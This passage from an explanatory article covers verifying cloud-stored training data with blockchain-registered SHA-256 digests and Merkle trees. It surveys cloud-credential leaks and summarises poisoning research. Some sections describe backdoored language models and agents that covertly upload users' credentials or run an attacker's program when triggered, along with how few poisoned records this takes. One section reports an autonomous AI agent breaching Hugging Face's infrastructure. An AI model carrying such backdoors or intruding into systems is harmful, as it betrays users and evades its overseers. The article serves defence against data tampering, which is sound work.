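# Using blockchain-recorded hashes to detect tampering with cloud-stored machine learning training data

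## Training data, hashes and smart contracts: the basic ideas

Machine learning fits a computer model to examples, called training data. Many organisations keep their training data in cloud storage, on computers that another company owns and runs. This is cheap and convenient, but the organisation cannot see what happens to its files between upload and training. Recording a hash of the data on a blockchain can show whether the files changed in the meantime. The party that assembled the dataset computes the hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and writes it to the blockchain, a public record that the storage company cannot edit. It then uploads the data. Anyone with access to the stored data can later compute the hash again and compare it with the recorded one.

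The public record is a smart contract, a small program on a blockchain. Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* that the contract never receives the files and cannot detect tampering itself. Tampering is detected only when somebody fetches the stored data, computes a new fingerprint and compares it with the recorded one. If nobody checks, the tampering goes undetected, and the contract still holds the fingerprint of the original data.

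### From assembly to training

Suppose a company wants to train a model to recognise road signs. It gathers photographs, some its own and some from public collections, converts them to one format, discards the unusable ones and labels each remaining photograph as, for example, stop, yield or speed limit. Witanto, Oktian and Lee (2022), in *Toward Data Integrity Architecture for Cloud-Based AI Systems*, call this stage data acquisition and curation, and regard it as critical because it determines the model's accuracy. The company is the data owner, which here means the party that assembles the dataset, computes its hash and registers it, whether or not it holds the copyright in the photographs.

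The data owner uploads the dataset to a cloud provider, the company that stores it. Many providers offer object stores, which keep each file, or object, as a string of bytes under a name called its key. Customers use web requests such as PUT to store an object and GET to fetch it. As Tadi and colleagues observe, a GET request can succeed even if the returned file differs from the one that the owner uploaded. The loss of an object may also go unnoticed until someone next requests it. Disk faults, software bugs, operators' mistakes and deliberate interference can all change or delete stored data. The scheme therefore does not trust the provider to keep the data unchanged. Even if the provider is honest, an intruder who has stolen a customer's password can do the same damage.

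Weeks or months after the upload, the trainer trains a model on the dataset. The trainer may be the data owner, a contractor, or a stranger who found the dataset useful. Training may also run on the provider's own machines, in which case the data owner never handles the files after uploading them. The training algorithm runs through the examples repeatedly and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its accuracy settles at the level the trainer wants, so an altered example affects the model. Deliberately altering training data to change how a model behaves is called data poisoning.

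The verifier is whoever recomputes the hash and compares it with the record. In work on cloud storage, this party is usually called the auditor. The verifier must be able to read the stored data but needs no secret key for the comparison, so the trainer, the data owner or an outsider such as a customer of the finished model can take this role.

### Hashes and digests

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of almost any size into an output of fixed length, called the digest. The word "hash" can refer to either the function or the digest. The *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), published by the US standards agency NIST, specifies SHA-256, the function that recurs throughout this subject. Its digest is 256 bits (32 bytes) long and is usually written as 64 characters, using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. The input can be anything from a single letter to a video archive, up to a limit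 of just under 2^64 bits, which is more than two million terabytes. The same input gives the same digest on every computer, and the calculation needs no key.

Any change to the input alters the output. Suppose a label file contains the single character 1, the code for one class of sign, with nothing after it, not even a line break. Its SHA-256 digest is

`6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b`

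Change the 1 to a 2 and the digest becomes

`d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35`

Nothing in the second line shows that the two files differ by one character. Comparing digests shows whether the files differ, but not where or by how much.

There are far more possible files than the 2^256 (roughly 10^77) possible digests, so some different files must have the same digest. The scheme relies on nobody being able to find such files. Second-preimage resistance means that, given a particular file, nobody can feasibly find another with the same digest. This makes it hard for a cloud provider to substitute data undetected, because the provider would need a different dataset that matches the digest already on record.

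Collision resistance is the stronger requirement that nobody can feasibly find any two files with the same digest, even when free to choose both. It matters when the person preparing the data might also be dishonest, because someone with a colliding pair could register the harmless file and later swap in the harmful one. Finding a collision in SHA-256 by trial takes about 2^128 attempts. At the whole Bitcoin network's 2015 rate of about 3 × 10^17 hashes a second, that would take about 36 trillion years. Researchers produced a practical collision for the older SHA-1 in 2017, which Tadi and colleagues give as a reason to choose the hash function with care.

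### Commitments and signatures

A commitment is a published value that fixes some data, so that nobody can later replace the data unnoticed. A common analogy is a prediction sealed in an envelope, handed over before the event and opened afterwards. The digest of a dataset can serve as a commitment because, once the data owner has published it, neither the owner nor anyone else can find a different dataset with the same digest.

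A digest alone does not always keep the data secret. Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, but anyone can hash guesses and compare the results with the recorded digest. A file containing only a one-character label could be identified in a few guesses. Adding a secret random number to the data before hashing prevents this. The risk is small for a large private dataset, but an outsider who suspects that a company used a particular public dataset could confirm it by hashing that dataset in the same way.

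A digest also does not show who published it. If it were stored in a text file beside the data, whoever altered the data could replace the digest too. A digital signature ties a message to a signer. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over the message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches that message and key. The check fails if the message changes, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. A signature proves only that the signer had the private key, so someone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

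### Blockchains, smart contracts and gas

A blockchain is a ledger of which many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy. The nodes add entries in batches, called blocks, and each block contains the digest of the block before it. Altering an old entry changes its block's digest, which then no longer matches the value in the next block, so the other nodes reject the altered version. The nodes agree on which block comes next by following a shared set of rules, the consensus protocol. Anyone may take part in a public chain such as Ethereum, while an operator or a group of organisations decides who may take part in a permissioned chain. A blockchain is not quite immutable, though it is often described that way. A competing version sometimes replaces the newest blocks. The operators of a permissioned chain could rewrite older blocks by agreement, and so could an attacker with most of a network's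 resources, although this would be extremely expensive on a large public chain.

Each entry in the ledger is a transaction, an instruction that its sender signs with a private key. The sender's address derives from the matching public key, so every transaction shows which key authorised it. A cloud provider without the data owner's private key cannot send a transaction in the owner's name.

*Introduction to smart contracts*, in Ethereum's documentation, defines a smart contract as a program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, made up of code and data at a specific address. Users run the program's functions by sending transactions to it, and the stored data changes only as the code allows. Every node that executes the contract must arrive at the same result. A contract therefore cannot open a web page or fetch a file from a cloud store, because two nodes fetching at different moments might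 get different data. It can work only with its own stored data and whatever a transaction delivers to it, so it cannot read the cloud-stored dataset to detect tampering.

Running programs on so many machines at once is costly, and the network charges for it. Gas is the unit that measures the computational effort an operation requires. The formula in *Gas and fees*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, is

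fee = gas used × (base fee + priority fee)

The protocol sets the base fee, and the sender adds the priority fee as a tip to the validator that puts the transaction into a block. A plain transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency, uses 21,000 gas. With a base fee of 10 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and a tip of 2 gwei, the transfer costs 21,000 × 12 = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ether. The charge also protects the network from spam and endless loops. Each sender sets a limit on the gas a transaction may use. If a program hits the limit, it stops and its changes are undone, but the sender still pays for the gas.

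Writing a new 32-byte value into a contract's storage is one of the most expensive operations. Designers therefore keep bulky data outside the blockchain (off-chain) and put only short commitments on-chain. For example, a contract can store the 32-byte digest of a million road-sign photographs instead of the photographs themselves.

### The scheme in three steps

With these pieces in place, the whole scheme is short.

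1. Hash and register. The data owner computes the digest of the finished dataset and sends it to the smart contract in a signed transaction, the registration. For a dataset of many files this digest is usually a Merkle root, the top of a tree of digests that depends on every file.
2. Store in the cloud. The data owner uploads the dataset to the cloud provider. The contract holds the digest and the provider holds the data.
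3. Recompute and compare. Before training, a verifier downloads the data, computes its digest by the same procedure and compares the result with the digest in the contract. If they match, the verifier has the data that the owner registered. If they differ, something changed, and the trainer should not use the data until someone has explained why.

The data owner may upload the dataset before registering its hash, as in the design of Tadi and colleagues, but should hash its own copy either way. If the owner hashed a copy downloaded from the provider, the recorded hash would match whatever the provider sent, even if the data had been altered. After registration, someone with control of the storage can still change a stop sign's label to "yield". To hide the change, that person would need either a different dataset with the same digest, or both the data owner's private key and a contract that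 lets the owner replace the record.

### Earlier proposals

The practice of putting dataset hashes in an Ethereum contract goes back at least to 2018, when Kurtulmus and Daniel proposed DanKu in *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts*. In this protocol, a contract pays a reward for a trained model. The buyer splits a dataset into small groups, appends a random number to each and places the hashes in the contract, which randomly picks groups for training and for testing. The buyer later sends the training groups to the contract, which checks them against the hashes. DanKu thus put the data on-chain, and it guarded against the buyer, who might otherwise use fake test data to avoid paying. An e-health proposal by Gadekallu, Manoj and colleagues (2020), *Blockchain based Attack Detection on Machine Learning Algorithms*, applied hash checking to cloud storage. It stored a medical cost dataset of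 1,338 rows in Google Cloud as encrypted fragments and recorded the dataset's hash in a simulated Ethereum contract. A user downloads the reassembled file, hashes it and compares the result with the recorded hash. The article demonstrates the workflow but does not test an actual attack or report costs. Witanto and colleagues then built the same comparison into a larger cloud architecture with identity checks, access control, logging and backups, assuming that the provider is untrustworthy. *Leveraging Centric Data Federated Learning Using Blockchain For Integrity Assurance* (2022) replaces the cloud provider with IPFS, a peer-to-peer storage network that locates files by their hashes. Trainers take the hash from the contract, use it to fetch the dataset and train off-chain. Tadi and colleagues (2026) measured the hash-and-compare pattern on a cloud-style object store, for stored files of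 any kind rather than training data in particular.

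## How someone with cloud access can silently alter training data

Designs that leave a dataset with a cloud provider guard against an attacker who can write to the stored files after the data owner has hashed them. According to Tadi and colleagues, such an attacker can edit, delete or rename objects, or store one object's content under another object's key. The attacker can also tamper with any supporting records the provider keeps, and may try to change the reference value that the verifier relies on. Tadi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot find different data with the same SHA-256 digest and does not have the data owner's private key.

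### Who can write to the files

A cloud store controls who may write data by checking credentials, such as a secret key or a signed link. It therefore treats requests from a thief who has a customer's key the same as requests from the customer.

Thieves collect these keys in bulk. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that routes requests to different AI models. The security firm Hudson Rock obtained the 153 GB archive of stolen files and traced part of it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). Screenshots from the archive show secret keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS, that the attackers captured while companies' automated build jobs were running. Another firm, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 organisations and cautioned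 that this measured exposure, not confirmed breaches. A stolen key gives the thief whatever permissions the company attached to it, and a job that prepares training data needs permission to write. If the company keeps its blockchain key in the same job, a thief can steal both keys and, where the contract lets the owner replace the record, hide the change.

Some people have legitimate write access. The data owner's engineers and outside labelling firms edit the files as part of their work, and the cloud provider's administrators run the machines that store them.

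Intruders can also get in through the company that hosts the data. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts many of the public datasets and models used in machine learning, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process uploads (Help Net Security, *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent*, 2026). From there the intruder collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its own models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public ones.

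### Storage left open to outsiders

An owner can also give write access away by mistake. In July 2020 Microsoft's AI research division put a link for downloading image-recognition models in a public code repository. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that grants access to files in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, the token gave "full control" of the entire storage account, so anyone with the link could overwrite or delete files as well as read them. In October 2021 the token's expiry date was changed to 2051. Wiz reported the problem on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later.

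Microsoft (2023) added that its scanner had detected this link, but that the finding had been wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft described what outsiders could read, chiefly the backups and messages of two former employees, and concluded that customers were not at risk. It did not discuss overwriting files. Wiz noted that an attacker could have planted malicious code in every model in the account, although it did not report that anyone had. The files were finished models, but the same token would have let an attacker alter a dataset in the same way.

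Surveys suggest that loose permissions are not rare. The security firm Tenable found that 5% of the organisations it studied that had set up Amazon Bedrock, a service for building on ready-made AI models, had at least one overly permissive bucket (a named container in an object store) of training data (reported in AWSInsider, 2025). *Stratosphere* (2023) describes a method for guessing bucket names from real naming patterns. The study analysed 2.1 million buckets, including those found this way on the Amazon, Google and Alibaba clouds. The method found 5.8 times as many buckets open to full write and delete access as earlier techniques had.

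A customer can lose control of the files even without making a mistake. Google's software kit for Vertex AI, its machine-learning platform, used to build a default bucket name from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID could create a bucket with that name first. The kit checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it, and uploaded the customer's files there. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Palo Alto Networks' security group Unit 42, describes a test in which its researchers exploited the flaw. A small program in the attacker's account detected the uploaded model after 0.8 seconds and had replaced it by 1.4 seconds. Google's service read the replacement at about 2.5 seconds, and the customer saw no sign that anything had happened. Unit 42 reported the flaw in March 2026, and Google completed its fixes in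 April.

The investigators in these cases did not report that anyone had altered stored training data, but outsiders had, or could have obtained, the access to do so. How often anyone uses such access is harder to establish, partly because an alteration leaves little visible trace.

### Why the change goes unnoticed

Unless the customer has turned on version history, a write to an existing key replaces the old bytes, and later GET requests succeed as before. The file that a training program then loads has the expected name, format and number of rows. Changing one label from 1 to 2 does not alter the file's size.

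Many datasets come with a checksum, a digest stored in a small file beside the data. The checksum catches a damaged download, but an attacker who changes a one-character label file from 1 to 2 can also replace its stored digest, `6b86b273…`, with the new one, `d4735e3a…`. A trainer who then downloads both files will find that they match. The checksums that object stores compute have the same weakness, because the store computes a new checksum whenever it accepts new bytes. Tadi and colleagues point out that an audit against a list of digests is only as trustworthy as the list.

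An attacker can alter training data without adding any new content. In the road-sign dataset, an attacker could swap the photographs stored under the keys of a stop sign and a yield sign, giving each photograph the other's label. Every file in the bucket would still be one that the owner uploaded, so a list of digests that doesn't record which key each digest belongs to would still match.

A dishonest provider can do more than a thief because it controls the machines that answer requests. It can return the original files to a verifier and altered ones to the trainer. Tadi and colleagues assume that an attacker can give inconsistent answers like these. The provider also keeps the access logs, where the customer would otherwise look for an unexpected write.

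Even if the provider is honest, the logs may be empty. Wiz found that Azure customers had to enable logging of SAS token use separately for each storage account, and pay extra. Azure did not record the creation of an account-level token, because the customer's browser generated it. An administrator could not list the tokens in circulation, and could cancel one only by replacing the key that had signed it, which also cancelled every other token signed with that key.

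After training, the owner could still notice that the model behaves badly. Owners usually test a new model's overall accuracy on examples held back from training, but a targeted alteration may barely change that accuracy.

### An experiment with 48 changed labels

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested this with a model that identifies vehicles by their sound. The data came from MELAUDIS, a set of recordings from microphones at road junctions in Melbourne. After filtering, it held about 9,600 clips, each of a single vehicle, in six classes. Cars made up 84.4% of the clips and trucks made up 2.7%, or about 260 clips, with about 182 of those in the training set. Dahme converted each clip to a spectrogram, an image of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, and trained a small image-recognition network on the spectrograms.

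Dahme picked truck clips at random from the training set and relabelled them as cars, leaving the recordings unchanged. Someone with write access to the bucket could do this by downloading one label file, editing 48 rows and uploading it again. Dahme ran each setting three times with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine such things as a network's initial state. The table gives the averages.

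| Truck clips relabelled as cars | Share of the dataset | Overall accuracy | Test trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 1.0% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 2.0% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

With 48 changed labels, almost every truck in the test became a car, and overall accuracy did not move.

A short calculation explains why overall accuracy is such a poor alarm. Let β be the share of trucks in the test data, t the fraction of trucks that the model gets right, and r the fraction of all other vehicles that it gets right. Overall accuracy is then

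accuracy = β × t + (1 − β) × r

If an attack lowers the truck figure from t to t′ and leaves r unchanged, overall accuracy falls by β × (t − t′). Because t and t′ both lie between 0 and 1, the loss cannot exceed β. For trucks, β is about 2.7%, so a model that went from recognising every truck to recognising none would lose about 2.7 percentage points. This limit is lower for rarer targets. An attack on cars, which make up 84.4% of the clips, could cause a much larger loss, which would be easier to notice.

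Dahme's claim that this bound holds for any model and any attack method is too broad. The bound holds only if the attack does not affect the other classes, and it depends on the targeted class's share of the test data, which may differ from its share of the training data. A loss of 2.7 points also goes unnoticed only where accuracy varies by about that much between training runs. Dahme recommends checking the results for each class separately, which would reveal the collapse in truck accuracy.

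Dahme reports no loss of accuracy after the attack, but accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points if the original model had recognised nearly all the trucks. Either the model became better at other classes, perhaps because it answered "car" more often, or it had recognised few trucks before the attack. For example, a model that mistook trucks for buses would score 0% in the table's last column before the attack and have little truck accuracy to lose. Dahme does not report how many trucks the original model classified correctly. A model that always answered "car" would have scored about 84%, only three points below the trained model.

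The experiment was also small. The 48 relabelled clips were about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set, so "0.5% of the dataset" understates how much of that class the attack changed. The setting with 192 relabelled trucks exceeds the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. The test set probably held about 39 trucks, since one of the reported rates, 94.87%, is exactly 37 out of 39. Dahme tested only one compact network. Dahme is also chief technology officer and a partner at Hack VC, which invests in cryptocurrency and blockchain companies, and the paper recommends a signed tree of hashes whose top digest the owner may publish on a blockchain. These details do not invalidate the experiment or affect the accuracy bound, but they are reasons to want somebody else to repeat the experiment on a larger dataset.

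Dahme also tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger was a 12-by-12-pixel white square in the corner of the relabelled spectrograms. The poisoned model classified 94.87% of trucks as cars with or without the square, so the changed labels caused all of the misclassification.

### How many records a backdoor needs

A working backdoor is harder to spot than a failure on trucks, because the model behaves normally in every test that lacks the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million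 to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments) for the largest.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as success.

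Adding 100 poisoned documents to the training data did not create a backdoor, but adding 250 did at every model size tested, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. At the 0.1% used in one such study, the attacker would have needed 260 million tokens for the largest model, about 600 times as many.

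The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An owner therefore cannot count on a large dataset to dilute the effect of a few bad records.

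However, the figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that normally follows. In a related experiment, further clean training gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Two studies from 2026 tried more harmful behaviours and needed more data.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models that operate software tools on a user's behalf. When the system date reached 2026, the poisoned models did the requested work but also uploaded the user's credentials to an attacker without mentioning it. In 161 runs with varying amounts of clean and poisoned data, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up 49% of the training set. Success became common at about 1,000. Again, success depended on the number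 of poisoned examples rather than their share, but the threshold was at least three times the earlier 250. Where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, however, most of the successfully poisoned models also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then put them through three more stages of training on clean data. The poisoned text taught the models to issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program when they saw a file path containing the word "anthropic". Many of the poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note describing a routine repair. After the clean training, the largest model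 issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger. It never did so on ordinary shell tasks, and its scores on standard tests matched those of an unpoisoned model.

The attack rarely worked at much lower doses. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, a string of unusual punctuation, the model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full dose. The 1.4% figure is imprecise because each low-dose setting was run only once, and the lowest dose had a higher success rate than the second lowest. A few hundred documents can plant a gibberish response in a model, but planting a harmful command that works reliably and survives later training seems to take far more.

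None of the three studies involves a breached cloud store, but they show how few records a cloud attacker may need to change. Souly and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, study an attacker who posts poisoned pages on the public web and waits for a developer to collect them. In the work of Pallakonda and colleagues, the attacker trains and publishes the model. Unlike someone posting web pages, an attacker with write access to the store can act after the data owner has finished filtering the data, and can overwrite existing records instead of adding new ones, so the number of records stays the same. A recorded hash can detect this tampering, but not poisoned web pages that the owner collected before hashing, because those would be part of the registered dataset.

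## Turning a dataset into one hash

To register a dataset of many files, the data owner must reduce them to one digest using a procedure that every verifier can repeat exactly. The owner can hash a single archive, keep a list of digests or build a Merkle tree. These methods differ in how much data the owner has to protect and how much work it takes to check one file.

### An archive, a list or a tree

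Suppose the road-sign dataset has a million photographs of 200 KB each, or 200 GB in total. The simplest method is to pack them into one archive file and hash that. The owner then has only 32 bytes to protect. But to check one photograph, a verifier has to read and hash all 200 GB, and a mismatch does not show which file changed.

The owner can instead hash each file separately and keep a list of the digests. Checking one photograph then takes one hash and one comparison, and a mismatch identifies the file that changed. But the list contains 32 MB of digests plus a million file names, and the owner has to protect all of it. Storing the list in a contract is expensive. Tadi and colleagues found that storing 1,000 digests on-chain used 252 times as much gas as storing one.

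Hashing the list avoids this problem. The owner records the digest of the list and leaves the list with the cloud provider. A verifier downloads the list, checks it against the recorded digest and then uses it to check the photograph. The drawback is that the verifier must download more than 32 MB to check a 200 KB file.

A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle patented in 1979, avoids most of that download. The owner hashes the digests in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one digest is left, the Merkle root. To check one photograph, a verifier needs the root, the photograph and a Merkle proof, which is the few other digests needed to compute the root from that photograph. Each level of the tree has half as many digests as the level below, and 2^20 is just over a million, so the proof for one of a million photographs contains at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

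| Method | What the owner must protect | What a verifier reads to check one photograph | Can the verifier locate a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash of an archive | 32 bytes | All 200 GB | No |
| List of digests | 32 MB of digests, plus the file names | The photograph | Yes |
| Hash of the list | 32 bytes | The photograph and the whole list | Yes, if the stored list is intact |
| Merkle tree | 32 bytes | The photograph and up to 20 digests | Yes, if the stored tree is intact |

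The root alone doesn't show where a change is, so Tadi and colleagues keep a copy of the whole tree in the cloud store beside the data. For 10,000 objects, the tree takes up about 772 KiB. This copy needs no protection, because a verifier can check that its top digest equals the recorded root and that each pair of digests hashes to the one above. The verifier then builds a second tree from the downloaded files and compares the two from the top down, following only the branches that differ. Finding one altered file among a million takes about 40 comparisons. An attacker who damages the stored tree can hide where the change is, but the root of the second tree will still differ from the recorded one.

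Tadi and colleagues point out that a tree does not reduce the work of checking every file, because the verifier still has to read them all. A trainer who will read the whole dataset could use the hash of a list just as well. The tree helps someone who wants to check only a few files. For example, a photographer could confirm that a particular picture was in the dataset without seeing the other 999,999.

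A tree also reduces the work of making corrections. If the owner replaces one photograph, they rehash only that file and about 20 nodes, whereas with a new archive they would have to hash all 200 GB. Adding a photograph in the middle of the order shifts every later file, so the owner has to rebuild much of the tree but does not have to rehash the other photographs. In tests by Tadi and colleagues, building a tree over 1,048,576 ready-made leaves took 0.72 seconds.

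### Building the tree

Tadi and colleagues give a complete recipe for files in an object store. In their formulas, kᵢ is the key (the name) of object number i, Dᵢ is its content, and ‖ joins two strings of bytes end to end. The symbols 0x00 and 0x01 stand for single bytes with the values 0 and 1. The owner sorts the objects by key and computes two values for each, the digest of its content and a leaf, which is an entry in the bottom row of the tree:

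Hᵢ = SHA256(Dᵢ)

ℓᵢ = SHA256(0x00 ‖ SHA256(kᵢ) ‖ Hᵢ)

Every node above the leaves is the hash of the two nodes below it:

P(left, right) = SHA256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

If a row has an odd number of nodes, the last one has no partner and moves up to the next row unchanged, which Tadi and colleagues call promotion. Each P hash merges two nodes into one, so a tree over n objects takes exactly n − 1 of them.

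For example, a dataset might contain five objects. In sorted order, they are `labels.csv`, which lists the class of each photograph, and the four photographs `signs/0001.jpg` to `signs/0004.jpg`. Their leaves are ℓ1 to ℓ5.

```
                 R
               /   \
          x1234     \
         /     \     \
      x12       x34   \
     /   \     /   \   \
    ℓ1   ℓ2   ℓ3   ℓ4   ℓ5
```

The owner computes x12 = P(ℓ1, ℓ2) and x34 = P(ℓ3, ℓ4), and promotes ℓ5. The next row has three nodes, so the owner computes x1234 = P(x12, x34) and promotes ℓ5 again. The root is R = P(x1234, ℓ5), and computing it takes four node hashes in total.

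Suppose an intruder changes the class of one photograph from stop to yield in the cloud copy of `labels.csv`. The file's content digest H1 changes, and so does the leaf ℓ1, which contains it. That changes x12, then x1234, then the root R. The other four leaves and x34 keep their old values, but the new root does not match the one in the contract.

Tadi and colleagues flipped one bit in a 4,339-byte object from a set of 1,000 objects. The object's digest changed from `966638ee…` to `351a68de…`, and the root they computed was `1dee077d…` instead of the registered root, `107037f0…`.

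To check only `labels.csv`, a verifier downloads that file and asks the provider for the proof, which consists of ℓ2, x34 and ℓ5. The verifier computes ℓ1 from the file, combines it with ℓ2 to get x12, with x34 to get x1234, and with ℓ5 to get R. The proof for `signs/0004.jpg` is a single digest, x1234, because promotion left its leaf close to the top. A proof for n objects contains at most log₂ n digests, rounded up. For 10,000 objects that is 14 digests, and the proof measured 495 bytes, including the object's key and a code showing which digests go on the left.

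The untrusted provider can supply the proof. If `labels.csv` has changed, the provider would need false digests that combine with the new leaf to produce the old root, and finding them would require a SHA-256 collision.

### What each part of the recipe prevents

The leaf includes the key because a file's name often contains information that training uses. Many image collections have one folder per class, so the folder in `stop/0001.jpg` labels the image as a stop sign. If the tree covered only the files' contents, sorted by name, an attacker could relabel every stop sign in a dataset with the folders `speed50`, `stop` and `yield` by renaming `stop` to `turn`. The files would keep their order and contents, so the root would not change. With the key in the leaf, the renaming changes every leaf in that folder, and therefore the root.

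The key also protects someone who checks one file. Without it, a provider asked for `signs/0001.jpg` could send the contents of `signs/0002.jpg` with a valid proof for those contents.

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from inner nodes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo et al., 2026) describes a system for pricing training data that includes a Merkle tree without prefixes. A leaf is the hash of a document, and an inner node is the hash of two concatenated digests. Someone could therefore present the 64 bytes ℓ1 ‖ ℓ2 as a document. Their hash is x12, a genuine node of the tree, so a proof for this fake document would lead to the correct root. Two such 64-byte files would also have the same root as the four real documents. The attacker cannot choose what these files contain, so they could not carry a backdoor, but a verifier would accept junk in place of registered data.

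Tadi and colleagues took the prefixes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) state in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that leaves and nodes must be hashed differently for second-preimage resistance. The prefixes matter particularly in the cloud-storage tree because leaves and inner nodes both hash 65 bytes, so length alone would not distinguish them.

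Promotion avoids an ambiguity in the method of Xu and colleagues, which pairs an odd node with a copy of itself. With that method, three documents have the same root as four documents in which the third appears twice. Some dataset sizes allow many more copies. A dataset of 1,025 documents has the same root as one of 2,048 in which the last document appears 1,024 times, because nearly every row has an odd node. An attacker could make one document half of the training data without changing the root. Recording the number of documents next to the root would expose the extra copies, and Tadi and colleagues also do that.

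They write that promotion prevents two different sequences of leaves from producing the same tree. This is true only if the prefixes are also used. Without them, the five-object tree above would have the same root as a three-object tree with leaves x12, x34 and ℓ5.

The published procedure still doesn't check a file's position. When the verifier asks for object 3, the provider answers with a key, a proof and directions for which digests go on the left. A provider that had lost object 3 could answer with the key and proof of object 4. The check would pass because object 4 is intact, and the verifier would wrongly record object 3 as intact. The method of Laurie and colleagues prevents this because the verifier works out the directions from the item's position and the total number of items, so a proof fits only one position. A verifier who already knows which key to expect would also catch the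 substitution.

### Settling the format before hashing

Two people can compute different roots from the same photographs if they prepare the files differently. The owner therefore has to fix the exact bytes and their order before hashing, and publish the rules with the root. Otherwise a verifier may get a mismatch even though nobody has changed the data.

Small differences in text files cause many of these false alarms. The label file that contains only the character 1 has a digest that starts with `6b86b273`. If an editor adds a line break at the end, the digest starts with `4355a46b`. Programs also differ in how they mark line endings, print decimal numbers and order the fields of a record. To avoid such differences when hashing the numbers inside a model, Xu and colleagues write them as JSON, a common text format, with the fields always in the same order. They also round each number to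 eight decimal places, because computers can differ in the last digits. After rounding, 0.123456781 and 0.123456784 both become 0.12345678, so changing one to the other leaves the digest the same. Rounding the values in a dataset is therefore suitable only if differences of that size do not matter.

For photographs, the safest approach is to hash the stored bytes and never re-encode them. Saving a JPEG again can change its bytes even if the picture looks the same. Hashing the decoded pixels would avoid that problem, but two decoding programs may produce slightly different pixels from the same file.

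The owner must also choose whether to hash the data before or after compressing it. A gzip file can include the time of compression, and different versions or settings of a program may compress the same data into different bytes. Archives usually record modification times and file owners too, so packing identical files twice can give two digests. Hashing the uncompressed contents avoids these differences, but the verifier must then decompress a file before knowing whether it is genuine, and opening untrusted files is risky, as the malicious dataset at Hugging Face showed. Hashing the compressed file lets the verifier check it before opening it, but the owner must then keep that exact file, since compressing the data again may not reproduce it.

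The order of the files matters because the root depends on the order of the leaves, and different computers may list the same folder in different orders. Sorting by name solves this only if everyone sorts the same way. A byte-by-byte sort puts `10.jpg` before `2.jpg` and capital letters before lowercase ones, while a file manager may do the opposite.

The tree also has to cover everything else that affects training, including the labels, the table that maps codes to signs, and the files that divide the data into training and test sets. Among the stages of a training pipeline, Dahme rates label files, feature manifests (lists of the processed examples) and the training-test split as highly exposed to attacks that change labels. An object store can also attach metadata to an object, such as a tag with its class. The leaf of Tadi and colleagues includes only the key and the content, so the root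 would not protect labels that a training program read from such tags. Details that change harmlessly, such as the date of last access, should stay out of the hash.

### Fields that run together

Dahme, whose vehicle-sound experiment needed only 48 changed labels, proposes a leaf for labelled recordings:

ℓᵢ = SHA256(idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ hᵢ(wav) ‖ hᵢ(feat))

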